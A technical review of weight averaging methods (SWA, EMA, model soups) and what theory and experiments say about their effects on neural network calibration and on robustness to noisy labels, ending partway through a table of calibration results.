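# Weight averaging and model soups: when they improve calibration and robustness to label noise, and when they do not

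## What is averaged, and how calibration and label noise are measured

Weight averaging combines several trained copies of a neural network into one. The copies must share an architecture, so that each weight in one copy has a counterpart in the others. Each weight in the averaged network is the mean of the corresponding weights in the copies. The averaged network needs no more memory than a single copy and runs just as fast. The usual reason for averaging is higher accuracy. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, argue that averaged networks also have more trustworthy confidence and are harmed less by wrong labels in the training data.

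The numbers in question are the network's weights. An image classifier combines the pixels of a picture with its weights, layer by layer, and ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so its confidence is 0.67.

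Training starts either from random weights or from the weights of a network already trained on another, usually broader, task, in which case it is called fine-tuning. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of labelled examples, computes the loss (a number that is high when the predictions are bad) and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step. One pass through the training data is an epoch, and a saved copy of the weights is a checkpoint. Because each batch is a random sample, the steps are noisy, and at a high learning rate the weights jitter around a good solution without settling on it. Most training recipes remove this jitter by shrinking the learning rate almost to zero, but averaging the weights can also remove it.

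### Averages along one run, and soups

The idea is older than deep learning. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, trace it to work on stochastic optimisation by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. Its best-known modern form is stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. They train a network in the ordinary way for all or most of its normal schedule, say three quarters. Then they carry on with a learning rate that either stays constant or falls and jumps back up in cycles. They save a checkpoint after every epoch, or at the low point of every cycle, and take the plain mean:

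w_SWA = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n) / n

A running mean gives the same average without storing all n checkpoints. The learning rate has to stay fairly high, because otherwise the checkpoints barely differ and averaging them has little effect. In the plots of Izmailov and colleagues, SGD at such a rate moves around the edge of a region of good weights, and the mean is nearer the middle.

An exponential moving average (EMA) also follows a single run, but it gives old weights less and less say. If x(t) stands for the weights at step t and a for a decay factor just below one, the update is

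x_EMA(t+1) = a·x_EMA(t) + (1−a)·x(t+1)

so the weights from k updates ago count for (1−a)·a^k. Morales-Brotons and colleagues use decay factors up to 0.998 and update the average every 16 training steps. At 0.998 a checkpoint's influence halves about every 346 updates, or roughly 5,500 steps. In their set-up, as in SWA, the average never feeds back into training. It is a by-product, and anyone who dislikes it can throw it away and keep the ordinary network.

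The ingredients of a model soup come from separate runs. When engineers fine-tune a pre-trained model they usually try many settings (learning rate, number of epochs, ways of distorting the training images), keep the best result and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, average the fine-tuned models instead. A uniform soup uses all k of them:

θ_soup = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_k) / k

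One bad ingredient can spoil that, so their main method is the greedy soup:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training, and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Add the next model provisionally and measure the validation accuracy of the new average.
4. Keep the newcomer if accuracy has not fallen, and drop it otherwise.
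5. Go on until every model has had its turn.

The greedy soup is, by construction, at least as accurate as the best single model on the validation set. This guarantee is only as reliable as the validation labels, and it does not extend to calibration, which is not used to select the models.

All of these methods differ from an ensemble, which runs every model on every input and averages the outputs. An ensemble of k models therefore takes k times as much compute to run as a single model. It can still work well when the networks are poorly matched, because each network runs separately, whereas weight averaging mixes their computations.

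Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using a stored mean and standard deviation. Averaging the weights changes those signals, so the stored statistics no longer fit. An averaged network may therefore perform poorly because of these statistics rather than its weights, which can make a comparison misleading. Izmailov and colleagues correct this by running the averaged network over the training data once more to collect fresh statistics, a step called batch-normalisation recomputation. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that their longest-memory averages failed without this step and recovered fully with it.

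### Why some networks can be averaged and others cannot

Averaging the weights of two good networks does not always produce a good network. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network outputs the sum of the two. This network computes the absolute value of x whether its weights are 1 and −1 or −1 and 1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

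Units in real networks can be reordered in the same way, and a layer of n units has n! orderings (n × (n−1) × … × 1) that all compute the same function. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) explain that naive averages of independently trained networks usually fail for this reason, because they combine units with unrelated roles.

To find out whether two networks can be averaged, researchers walk along the straight line between them in weight space, θ(λ) = (1−λ)·θ_A + λ·θ_B, with λ going from 0 to 1, and measure the loss L on the way. The loss barrier is the largest rise above what the two ends would lead one to expect:

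barrier = max over λ of [ L(θ(λ)) − (1−λ)·L(θ_A) − λ·L(θ_B) ]

*REPAIR* (2022), a paper on interpolating between independently trained networks, gives this definition. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is near zero. A connected low-loss region is a part of weight space in which one can move between trained models without the loss rising much.

Definitions of the barrier vary slightly, which matters when the two ends are unequal. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses classification error instead of loss and subtracts the mean of the two ends. Song and Zheng subtract the worse end. Suppose the loss or error is 0.2 at one end, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.6 at the other end, with straight lines between these points. The barrier is then 0.1 by the formula above, 0.2 if one subtracts the mean, and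 zero if one subtracts the worse end, even though the averaged model is much worse than the better of the two original models.

A barrier also describes only the worst point on the line. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, note that this point tends to lie near the midpoint, which is the equal average of the two models. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), a paper on aligning the units of separately trained networks, shows a line with a positive barrier even though some models along it have lower loss than either end. A low barrier therefore indicates that averaging is safe, but not whether it helps.

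Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two networks must share to stay connected. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random data order and image distortions. When they split the copies at the very start, with identical random weights, the error between the finished networks rose to the level of guessing for every network except the smallest. When they split a 20-layer image network (a ResNet-20) after 3% of training, the rise fell below two percentage points, their threshold for a connected pair. A larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, needed about 20%. To check whether late copies stayed connected only because they had less time to drift apart, the researchers gave copies of two of the smaller networks a full-length training run after the split, and the result was the same.

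Fine-tuning is the extreme case, because the models share all of pre-training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models were also much closer together. On one set of photographs, two of them were 193 apart, compared with 815 for two models trained from random weights. Distance matters because, as Song and Zheng explain, the loss at the midpoint can exceed the mean of the two models' losses by at most one eighth of the loss surface's greatest curvature times the squared distance. For the same curvature, this limit is about 18 times lower for the fine-tuned pair. The actual excess may be smaller than the limit, even for networks that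 are far apart.

The swapped units are the likely explanation. Pre-training gives each hidden unit a role, and fine-tuning mostly preserves those roles, so units in the same position in two fine-tuned models have similar functions. In a network with random weights, the units have no roles yet, and small chance differences early in training can determine which role each unit takes.

A shared starting model is neither strictly necessary nor always enough. Reordering the units of one network to match another can remove the barrier between very wide, independently trained networks, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening the networks can do so even without reordering. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that text classifiers fine-tuned from one pre-trained model can end up in a few separate regions. For soups, though, a shared starting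 model is still the norm. *Self-Soupervision* (Fuller, Green and Shelhamer, 2026) lists the known cases in which ingredients can be mixed despite differences in data order, settings, datasets or training rewards, and in all of them the ingredients share a starting model.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard picture: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins B_1 to B_M by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

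ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions. Half have confidence 0.9, and 80% of those are right. The other half have confidence 0.6, and 65% of those are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, each with a weight of one half, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075, or 7.5%. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but ECE uses only the absolute value of each gap, so two models with the same ECE can need opposite corrections.

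ECE also depends on the bins. With all 200 predictions in one bin, the mean confidence is 0.75, the accuracy is 0.725 and the ECE is only 0.025, because the two errors partly cancel. Very small bins inflate ECE instead. In a bin of 100 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model at confidence 0.8, chance will typically move the accuracy about three percentage points away from 0.8, and ECE counts that difference as error. There is no standard choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) uses 10, and Morales-Brotons and colleagues use 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. An ECE of 4% in one paper and 3% in another is therefore no evidence that the second model is better calibrated.

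A more serious weakness of ECE is that a useless model can score perfectly. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every image has confidence 0.1, accuracy 0.1 and an ECE of zero. Careful studies therefore report other scores as well. Cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it. The Brier score sums the squared differences between each class's predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). It cannot exceed 2 on any one example, so a single confident mistake affects it less. The useless model scores 2.30 on cross-entropy and 0.90 on the Brier score, while a perfect model would score zero on both.

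In expectation, both scores are lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. But they also improve when the model gets more answers right, so a fall in cross-entropy alone does not prove better calibration. Distinguishing better calibration from higher accuracy requires ECE and at least one of these scores.

Modern networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism: once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making its confidence more extreme. Their remedy, temperature scaling, takes little computation. It divides all logits by one number T before the softmax, with T chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from earlier become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does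 not change.

Temperature scaling is a fairly strong baseline for weight averaging to beat. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. If averaging merely lowers overall confidence, fitting a single temperature could do the same without any extra checkpoints. It is more informative to compare models after fitting a temperature to each. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends this because differences in overall confidence can mask other differences between models. However, temperature scaling cannot correct every calibration error. In the example with 200 predictions, a higher T would improve calibration for the overconfident half and worsen it for the underconfident half.

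### Wrong labels, and what to test on

Label noise means wrong labels in the data. Experiments use several forms of it, and a method that copes with one may not cope with another. The simplest is symmetric noise, or random flips, where the experimenter replaces each true label with probability ε by one of the other K−1 classes, chosen uniformly at random. Class-dependent noise makes some confusions more common than others. For example, a truck is mislabeled as an automobile more often than as a frog, but every truck has the same chance of each error. Human errors depend on the individual example, so people are more likely to mislabel a blurry truck seen from the front than one seen clearly from the side.

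That last difference makes human errors harder for a network to avoid learning. Random flips contradict the general pattern in the data, so a network can fit them only by memorising the wrong labels of particular examples. Human mistakes cluster on images that look alike, so they form a pattern that the network can learn.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) built two datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, by paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each image. A majority vote gives labels that are 9% wrong, and a single worker's labels are 17 to 18% wrong. The noisiest set, called "worst", uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, and is 40.21% wrong. Workers did make these mistakes,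 but the selection raises the error rate, so it is a poor measure of how careless annotators are. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, and 40.20% of the labels are wrong without any such selection.

Some of the "errors" are debatable. For example, a picture of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

To check that human noise depends on the image, Wei and colleagues divided the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures and compared the patterns of mistakes. The patterns differed between clusters far more than they would if the noise depended only on the class. On the worst set, a network trained in the standard way was 9 percentage points less accurate than one trained on artificial noise with the same class-to-class error rates. Results with artificial noise may therefore overstate how well a method handles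 human noise.

Wei and colleagues left the test images and their official labels unchanged, which matters because noisy test labels would distort measured accuracy and calibration. Suppose random flips among ten classes made 40% of the test labels wrong. A model that is right on 95% of the images would agree with only about 57% of the labels. If its confidence were 0.95, matching its true accuracy, it would look overconfident by about 38 percentage points. Human noise makes the distortion worse, because a model that has learned the annotators' habitual mistakes is scored as correct when it repeats them.

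A model trained on noisy labels can be underconfident when tested on clean ones. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces the probabilities of its training labels, including the wrong ones. With 40% random flips, a model that did this perfectly would give the true class a probability of 0.6 and pick it every time. Against clean labels, it would be 100% accurate and underconfident by 40 percentage points. Noise in held-out labels raises the same issue, since both the greedy soup and temperature scaling depend on them. Fitting a temperature to a noisy validation set pulls the model's confidence towards its agreement with the noisy labels, which is lower than its real accuracy.

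## What the mathematics predicts about averaged weights

Averaging removes the errors that differ between ingredients and keeps those they share. Most of the theory is about which errors belong to which group. Nearly all the exact results are for quadratic losses or linear models, so for a deep network they are predictions to test rather than guarantees.

### Jitter around a minimum

Take a model with one weight x and the loss L(x) = ½cx². The minimum is at zero, and c is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards. The gradient from one batch is cx plus random noise ξ with variance σ², so a step of size η gives

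x(t+1) = (1 − ηc)·x(t) − η·ξ(t)

Each step shrinks the old error and adds fresh noise. The variance V of x stops changing once these balance, that is, when V = (1 − ηc)²·V + η²σ². Solving for V gives

V = ησ² / (c·(2 − ηc))

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why SGD at a constant learning rate never settles. With curvature 1, a step size of 0.1 and unit noise, V is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053. Larger batches lower V, but longer training does not. According to *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019), which studies the same kind of model, the excess loss falls in proportion to the batch size. A higher learning rate reaches the steady state sooner, but at a higher loss.

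Now average the last 1,000 iterates (the values of x after each of the last 1,000 steps). If they were independent, the variance of their mean would be 0.053/1,000. But neighbouring iterates have a correlation of 0.9, and iterates k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. Adding up these correlations multiplies the variance by about 19, which brings it to 0.001. The 1,000 iterates are therefore worth only about 53 independent ones, though that is still a large reduction. For a long average of n iterates, the general result is

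Var(mean) ≈ σ² / (n·c²)

The result does not depend on the step size. Smaller steps reduce the jitter but also make successive iterates more alike, and the two effects cancel. In this model, at least, a high learning rate does not reduce final precision as long as one averages the iterates.

An exponential moving average does about as well. With b = 1 − ηc and decay factor a, Hu and colleagues show that the fraction of the variance left over is

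(1−a)(1+ab) / ((1+a)(1−ab))

For a = 0.998, updated at every step, that is 1.9%, which again leaves about 0.001.

If the curvature c is 0.001 instead of 1, the same EMA removes only about 5% of the variance. SGD drifts so slowly along such a direction that all the iterates within the EMA's memory are nearly the same, so averaging them achieves little. Li and Gu (2025), in *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average*, prove a many-dimensional version of this for linear regression. Up to constant factors, EMA lowers the noise only in directions whose curvature exceeds (1−a)/η, which is 0.02 here. For a plain average of the last N iterates, the cut-off is 1/(ηN), which also appears in a shorter proof by Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025) in *A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging*. A longer memory lowers the noise in flatter directions too, but it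 also includes older and worse weights in the average.

Including early iterates can make the average much less accurate. If a run starts at x = 10, the starting point contributes only 0.0003 to the iterate after 100 steps, but it still shifts the mean of the first 1,000 iterates by 0.1. The square of that shift is 0.01, ten times the variance of that mean. The usual remedy is tail averaging, which discards the first s iterates and averages the rest. SWA is a version of it.

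The standard theorem on tail averaging comes from Jain, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Parallelizing Stochastic Gradient Descent for Least Squares Regression*. They consider a linear model with d weights, trained by SGD on n examples whose labels carry random noise of variance σ². With one example per step and a suitable constant step size, the expected excess loss of the tail average is at most

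(2κ²/(n−s)²)·exp(−s/κ)·(initial excess loss) + 4dσ²/(n−s)

Here κ is large when the loss curves very little in some directions relative to the size of the inputs. With 100 weights, unit noise, κ = 1,000 and an average over the second half of 100,000 steps, the term that depends on the starting point is negligible and the noise term is 0.008. No method can beat dσ²/n by more than a constant factor, so tail averaging is close to the best possible. The effect of the starting point fades just as quickly in the last iterate, but too much noise remains, while averaging over the whole run leaves little noise but makes that effect fade slowly.

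EMA has a practical advantage over tail averaging because it doesn't require choosing in advance where the tail begins. Li and Gu prove that EMA's dependence on the starting point decays exponentially with the length of the run.

These results assume that the loss is symmetric around its minimum. When the loss rises more steeply on one side, SGD spends more time on the gentler side, and the average ends up there. Hu and colleagues prove this for the loss x²/2 + a(sin x − x), where a is now a constant between 0 and 1. Its minimum is at zero, but the long-run mean of SGD lies to the right of it. For a = 0.5 and the step size and noise used above, the offset is about 0.013. This is smaller than the remaining jitter of a 1,000-iterate average, which has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Beyond roughly 6,000 iterates, the offset is the larger error, and more averaging cannot remove it.

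Hu and colleagues also trained an image generator with 675 million parameters and scored its pictures by FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). After 400,000 steps, shrinking the learning rate over the last 40,000 steps gave 9.49 without averaging. EMA at a constant learning rate gave 9.21, and combining the two gave 9.12. The benefits of learning-rate decay and averaging therefore overlap less in a real network than the one-weight model suggests. Schedule-Free did better still, at 9.05. It feeds the average back into training by computing each gradient at a blend of the current weights and their average. These results concern image quality in one set-up and do not bear directly on calibration.

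### Noise that stays in the dataset

The theorem of Jain and colleagues assumes that every step uses a fresh example. This matters a great deal for label noise because real training goes over the same examples many times, so a wrong label pulls the weights in the same wrong direction on every pass.

Suppose we estimate a number whose true value is 0 from 100 labels, each with a random error of variance 1. The training loss is the mean of ½(x − y)² over the labels y. Its minimum is the mean label, which is typically about 0.1 from the true value. SGD, using one label at a time, fluctuates around the mean label with a variance of about 0.053. Averaging a million iterates removes nearly all of this fluctuation and gives an estimate within about 0.001 of the mean label, but still about 0.1 from the true value.

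Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, prove a general version for linear models that can fit every training label exactly. They compare SGD with full gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step and so has no sampling noise:

expected excess loss of SGD = excess loss of gradient descent + fluctuation error

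The fluctuation error is always positive and is the only part of the error that comes from sampling. With suitable step sizes, both methods converge to the same weights, which reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. Averaging can shrink the fluctuation error, but it does not distinguish wrong labels from right ones.

For some data distributions, a linear model can fit all its noisy training labels exactly and still predict new examples well, which is called benign overfitting. This depends on the data, and averaging the weights does not cause it.

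Averaging along a run can weaken the influence of wrong labels in one way. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, point out that for a fixed dataset the expected SGD iterate equals the gradient-descent iterate at the same step. The expected average of the SGD iterates is therefore the average of the gradient-descent path. That path starts at weights that have fitted nothing, so its average lags behind its final weights.

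If each step of gradient descent closes one thousandth of the remaining gap between the weights and their best fit to the training labels in some direction, then after 1,000 steps the last iterate has closed 63% of the original gap, while the average of all 1,000 iterates has closed 37%. Stopping at about step 460 would have had the same effect in that direction as averaging. If wrong labels act mainly through directions that the model learns slowly, the average will reflect them less than the last iterate does, but it will also reflect less of any true pattern in those directions. The benefit disappears if training continues until all the averaged iterates have fitted the wrong labels.

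Averaging changes the error by constant factors and leaves its growth rates the same. For inputs whose curvatures fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, Lin and colleagues prove that the label-noise part of the error grows with the square root of the number of steps, until the number of weights caps it, and is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. They state that the same rates hold for the average of constant-step iterates and support this with simulations. Doubling the number of examples therefore halves the label-noise error, a reduction that averaging more iterates does not provide.

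More data would not help with every kind of label noise. These theorems assume that the errors for any given input average to zero, so they cancel out in a large enough dataset, but human mistakes often do not average to zero. If 60% of annotators mistake a blurry truck seen from the front for an automobile, the training loss for such pictures is lowest when the model predicts "automobile", however many pictures one collects, and averaged weights will also settle near that prediction.

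Morales-Brotons and colleagues conjecture that averaging could also help by allowing a higher learning rate late in training, because the extra noise in SGD might steer the network towards solutions that memorise less. This does not happen in the quadratic model, where the noise affects how far the iterates scatter but not their mean. The quadratic theory therefore cannot explain why averaged networks would resist wrong labels better than networks stopped early at the right time. Whether they do has to be tested with memorisation curves from real networks.

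### Errors that the ingredients share

Soups raise the same issue with separate runs in place of iterates. Let M models each have an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of M variances and M(M−1) covariances, divided by M²:

(Mσ² + M(M−1)·ρσ²) / M² = ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/M

Averaging ten models with no correlation leaves a variance of 0.10σ². If the correlation is 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ², and going from ten models to a hundred lowers it only to 0.505σ², because no number of models can bring it below 0.5σ².

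The estimation task with 100 noisy labels fits this formula. Ten runs on the same labels all centre on the mean label, whose error has variance 0.010, and each run adds its own jitter with variance 0.053. The correlation between runs is therefore about 0.16, and averaging the ten leaves a variance of about 0.015, mostly from the label error that all ten share.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend this to neural networks. For squared error and M training runs drawn from the same distribution of settings, they prove that the expected error of the weight average on an input is

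bias² + var/M + ((M−1)/M)·cov + O(Δ²)

The bias is the gap between the true answer and the mean prediction over all possible runs. The variance measures how much one run's prediction scatters around that mean, and the covariance measures how much two runs err together. If the covariance is ρ times the variance, the middle two terms reduce to the earlier shared-error formula. The new term is the locality term, O(Δ²), where Δ is the distance from the average to the farthest ingredient. It accounts for averaging weights instead of predictions. The decomposition is a theorem, but it does not give the size of the locality term, which depends on how nonlinearly the network's output changes between the ingredients.

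Averaging does not reduce the bias. Ramé and colleagues illustrate this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label during training and the correlation reverses at test time. Every run learns to rely on colour, so averaging the runs does not help.

The covariance term is smaller, which lowers the predicted error, when runs err differently, for instance because they used different learning rates or image distortions. But runs that differ more also tend to have weights that are further apart, which increases the locality term. There is some evidence that real soups benefit from diversity. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the directions in which two models had moved from their shared starting point, and found that pairs closer to a right angle tended to gain more accuracy from averaging. This is a correlation, and they did not isolate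 the angle as the cause.

Ramé and colleagues assume noise-free labels, so their formula has to be extended to include wrong ones. Wrong labels count as bias if we treat the training set as fixed, because they shift the mean prediction, and as covariance if we treat it as one random draw shared by all the ingredients. Averaging does not remove this error in either case. Training the ingredients on independently labelled data would turn part of it into variance, which averaging can reduce, but the ingredients of a soup are usually all trained on the same labels.

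A popular rival explanation is that averaged weights often lie in flat regions, where the loss hardly rises in any direction. Many researchers expect models in such regions to do better on new data. Ramé and colleagues object that sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks out flat regions directly, does worse than weight averaging on data unlike the training data. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) constructs a smooth convex problem in which a perfectly flat minimum of the training loss does badly on new data while a sharp minimum does as well as possible. Flatness alone therefore does not guarantee good performance on new data, but the theorem does not show that flat minima usually do badly, and flatness may still be a useful sign in ordinary networks.

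### From averaged weights to averaged logits

Squared error is a poor guide to confidence, which depends on the logits. The link between weights and logits is simple when the ingredients are close together. Near the averaged weights θ̄, the logits of ingredient m are approximately

f(θ_m) ≈ f(θ̄) + (θ_m − θ̄)·∇f(θ̄)

The deviations θ_m − θ̄ add up to zero, so averaging both sides leaves only f(θ̄) on the right. The averaged network's logits are therefore the average of the ingredients' logits. This is exact if the logits are linear in the weights over the whole region. Otherwise the error grows with the square of the distance Δ, as Ramé and colleagues state in a lemma. For example, if two models give the logits (4, 0) and (0, 2) for the same picture, their weight average gives (2, 1) in the linear regime, so its confidence is 0.73.

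How good is the approximation for actual soups? Wortsman and colleagues derived a formula for the difference in cross-entropy between a soup of two models and an ensemble that averages their logits:

L_soup − L_ens ≈ (α(1−α)/2)·( −L″_soup + β²·E_x Var_Y[Δf_Y(x)] )

The second model has weight α, so an equal mix gives a factor of 1/8 in front. β is the inverse temperature, chosen to calibrate the soup. A negative result means the soup is better.

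L″_soup is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two models. It enters with a minus sign, so a bowl-shaped loss favours the soup. The variance term depends on Δf, the difference between the two models' logits for a picture. It measures how much the entry of Δf for class Y varies when Y is drawn at random from the soup's probabilities. This term can never be negative, so it can only favour the ensemble. It is small when the two models have similar logits, or when the soup is nearly certain and almost every draw gives the same class.

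The soup beats the ensemble only if the loss curves more than it would if the logits changed linearly between the two models. A bowl-shaped loss therefore does not guarantee that the soup is better. In the example above, the logit differences are −4 and 2, and with β = 1 the variance term is 0.73 × 0.27 × 6², or about 7.1. If the logits change linearly, the curvature of the loss at the midpoint is also about 7.1, and the terms cancel because the soup and the ensemble are then the same.

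The formula is an approximation. It assumes that the soup's logits are close to the ensemble's, that the logits are roughly quadratic along the line between the two models, and that their slope at the soup is close to the difference between the two ends. All of these assumptions fail when the models are far apart. Wortsman and colleagues checked the formula on 21 pairs of models based on CLIP, an image model pre-trained on captioned pictures, with eleven mixing weights per pair. When they left out models fine-tuned at their highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the true difference in loss and usually had the right sign. They did not expect it to be accurate at 10⁻⁴, where the fine-tuned weights end up far from the starting model and the greedy soup often rejects them. Setting β to 1 instead of fitting it made the formula much worse at predicting differences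 in error.

The formula is less useful for calibration than it appears. The fitted temperature removes overall overconfidence or underconfidence, which is often most of the calibration error. The formula also compares averaged weights with an ensemble that averages logits, while many ensembles in calibration research average probabilities.

### Why averaging probabilities lowers confidence more

The choice between logits and probabilities matters considerably when models disagree. The table gives the confidence of the combined prediction for two pairs of models.

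| Logits of the two models | Their own confidence | After averaging logits | After averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.98 and 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| (4, 0) and (2, 0) | 0.98 and 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

When the models prefer different classes, both kinds of averaging lower the confidence, but averaging probabilities lowers it much more. When they agree, the probability average is exactly as confident as the models are on average, 0.93, and the logit average is slightly more confident than that. A soup in the linear regime should therefore lose some confidence on disputed pictures and gain a little on easy ones. Which effect wins over a whole test set depends on how often the ingredients disagree, and the mathematics alone cannot settle it. (If the ingredients are so close that their logits barely differ, the softmax is practically linear too, and the two kinds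 of averaging coincide.)

For probabilities there is a definite answer. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, define a score for problems with two classes, where y is 1 or 0 and p is the predicted probability that y is 1:

DC(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

The score is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Like a signed error over the whole test set, it can also be zero because opposite errors cancel. For an equal average of K models, a few lines of algebra give

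DC(average) = mean DC of the models − (1/K²)·Σ_i Σ_j E[(p_i − p_j)²]

The subtracted sum is positive whenever two of the models differ, so averaging their probabilities always shifts the score towards underconfidence, and the shift grows as the models disagree more. If two models each have a score of zero and their probabilities are typically 0.2 apart, their average scores −0.02. This is an exact identity. For more than two classes, Rahaman and Thiery use a weaker argument based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The entropy of an averaged prediction is never lower than the average entropy of the individual predictions.

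The push moves overconfident models towards calibration, and calibrated or underconfident models away from it. On three image datasets with small training sets, Rahaman and Thiery found that an ensemble of 30 networks was consistently less confident than its members, which improved calibration only when the members were overconfident. They also trained networks with mixup, which blends pairs of training images along with their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. Ensembles of these networks had a higher ECE than single models. On CIFAR-100, combining twenty networks raised ECE from 3.34% to 5.49% with SWAG, a method that samples weights around an SWA average, and from 4.92% to 9.05% with MC-Dropout, which switches off random units at test time.

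They advise averaging first and fitting the temperature afterwards. Calibrating each model separately and then averaging their probabilities makes the result underconfident again whenever the models disagree. In their experiments with little training data, averaging first could halve the ECE compared with an ordinary ensemble. The order also matters for a soup, because a temperature fitted to one ingredient may not suit a network whose logits are a mixture of several ingredients' logits.

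None of this automatically applies to soups, because the identity is about probabilities and a soup averages weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that their soups did not get the calibration gains that ensembles did. This would be expected if weight averaging behaves more like averaging logits.

Whether averaging raises or lowers confidence matters more when the networks were trained on wrong labels. If randomly flipped labels have already made the networks underconfident on clean test images, an ensemble of them will be even more underconfident, though it may be more accurate. A soup could be more or less underconfident than its ingredients, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the underconfidence, because every ingredient learned it from the same labels.

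## Calibration experiments with checkpoints from one training run

The mathematics does not determine whether an averaged network should be more or less confident than the networks it combines. Experiments can settle this, but most of them change more than the averaging. The averaged network often comes from an earlier point in training than the unaveraged network it is compared with. Its overall confidence may also have shifted in a way that rescaling with a single temperature could reproduce without averaging. The experiments below all use the datasets' ordinary labels, with no deliberately added errors.

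### Gains with EMA, and the images behind them

The most detailed test of EMA comes from Morales-Brotons and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18, a WideResNet-28-10 and a VGG-16 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They ran each set-up three times, lowering the learning rate smoothly almost to zero. The baseline is the SGD network at or near the end of the run. The EMA comes from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, with batch-normalisation statistics recomputed where the network has them.

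The table gives ECE in per cent, first without EMA and then with it. For "held-out" results, the network was trained on 80% of the training images and evaluated on the other 20%. For "test" results, it was trained on all the training images and evaluated on the separate test set.

| Network and dataset | Held-out | Held-out, after temperature scaling | Test | Test, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
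| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.57 → 8.12 | 12.17 → 3.64 | 19.06 → 5.66 | 15.85 → 3.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 11.75 → 9.46 | 4.67 → 3.13 | 11.47 → 7.96 | 7.16 → 5.77 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 6.38 → 6.20 | 5.60 → 3.37 | 4.88 → 5.03 | 8.24 → 2.91 |
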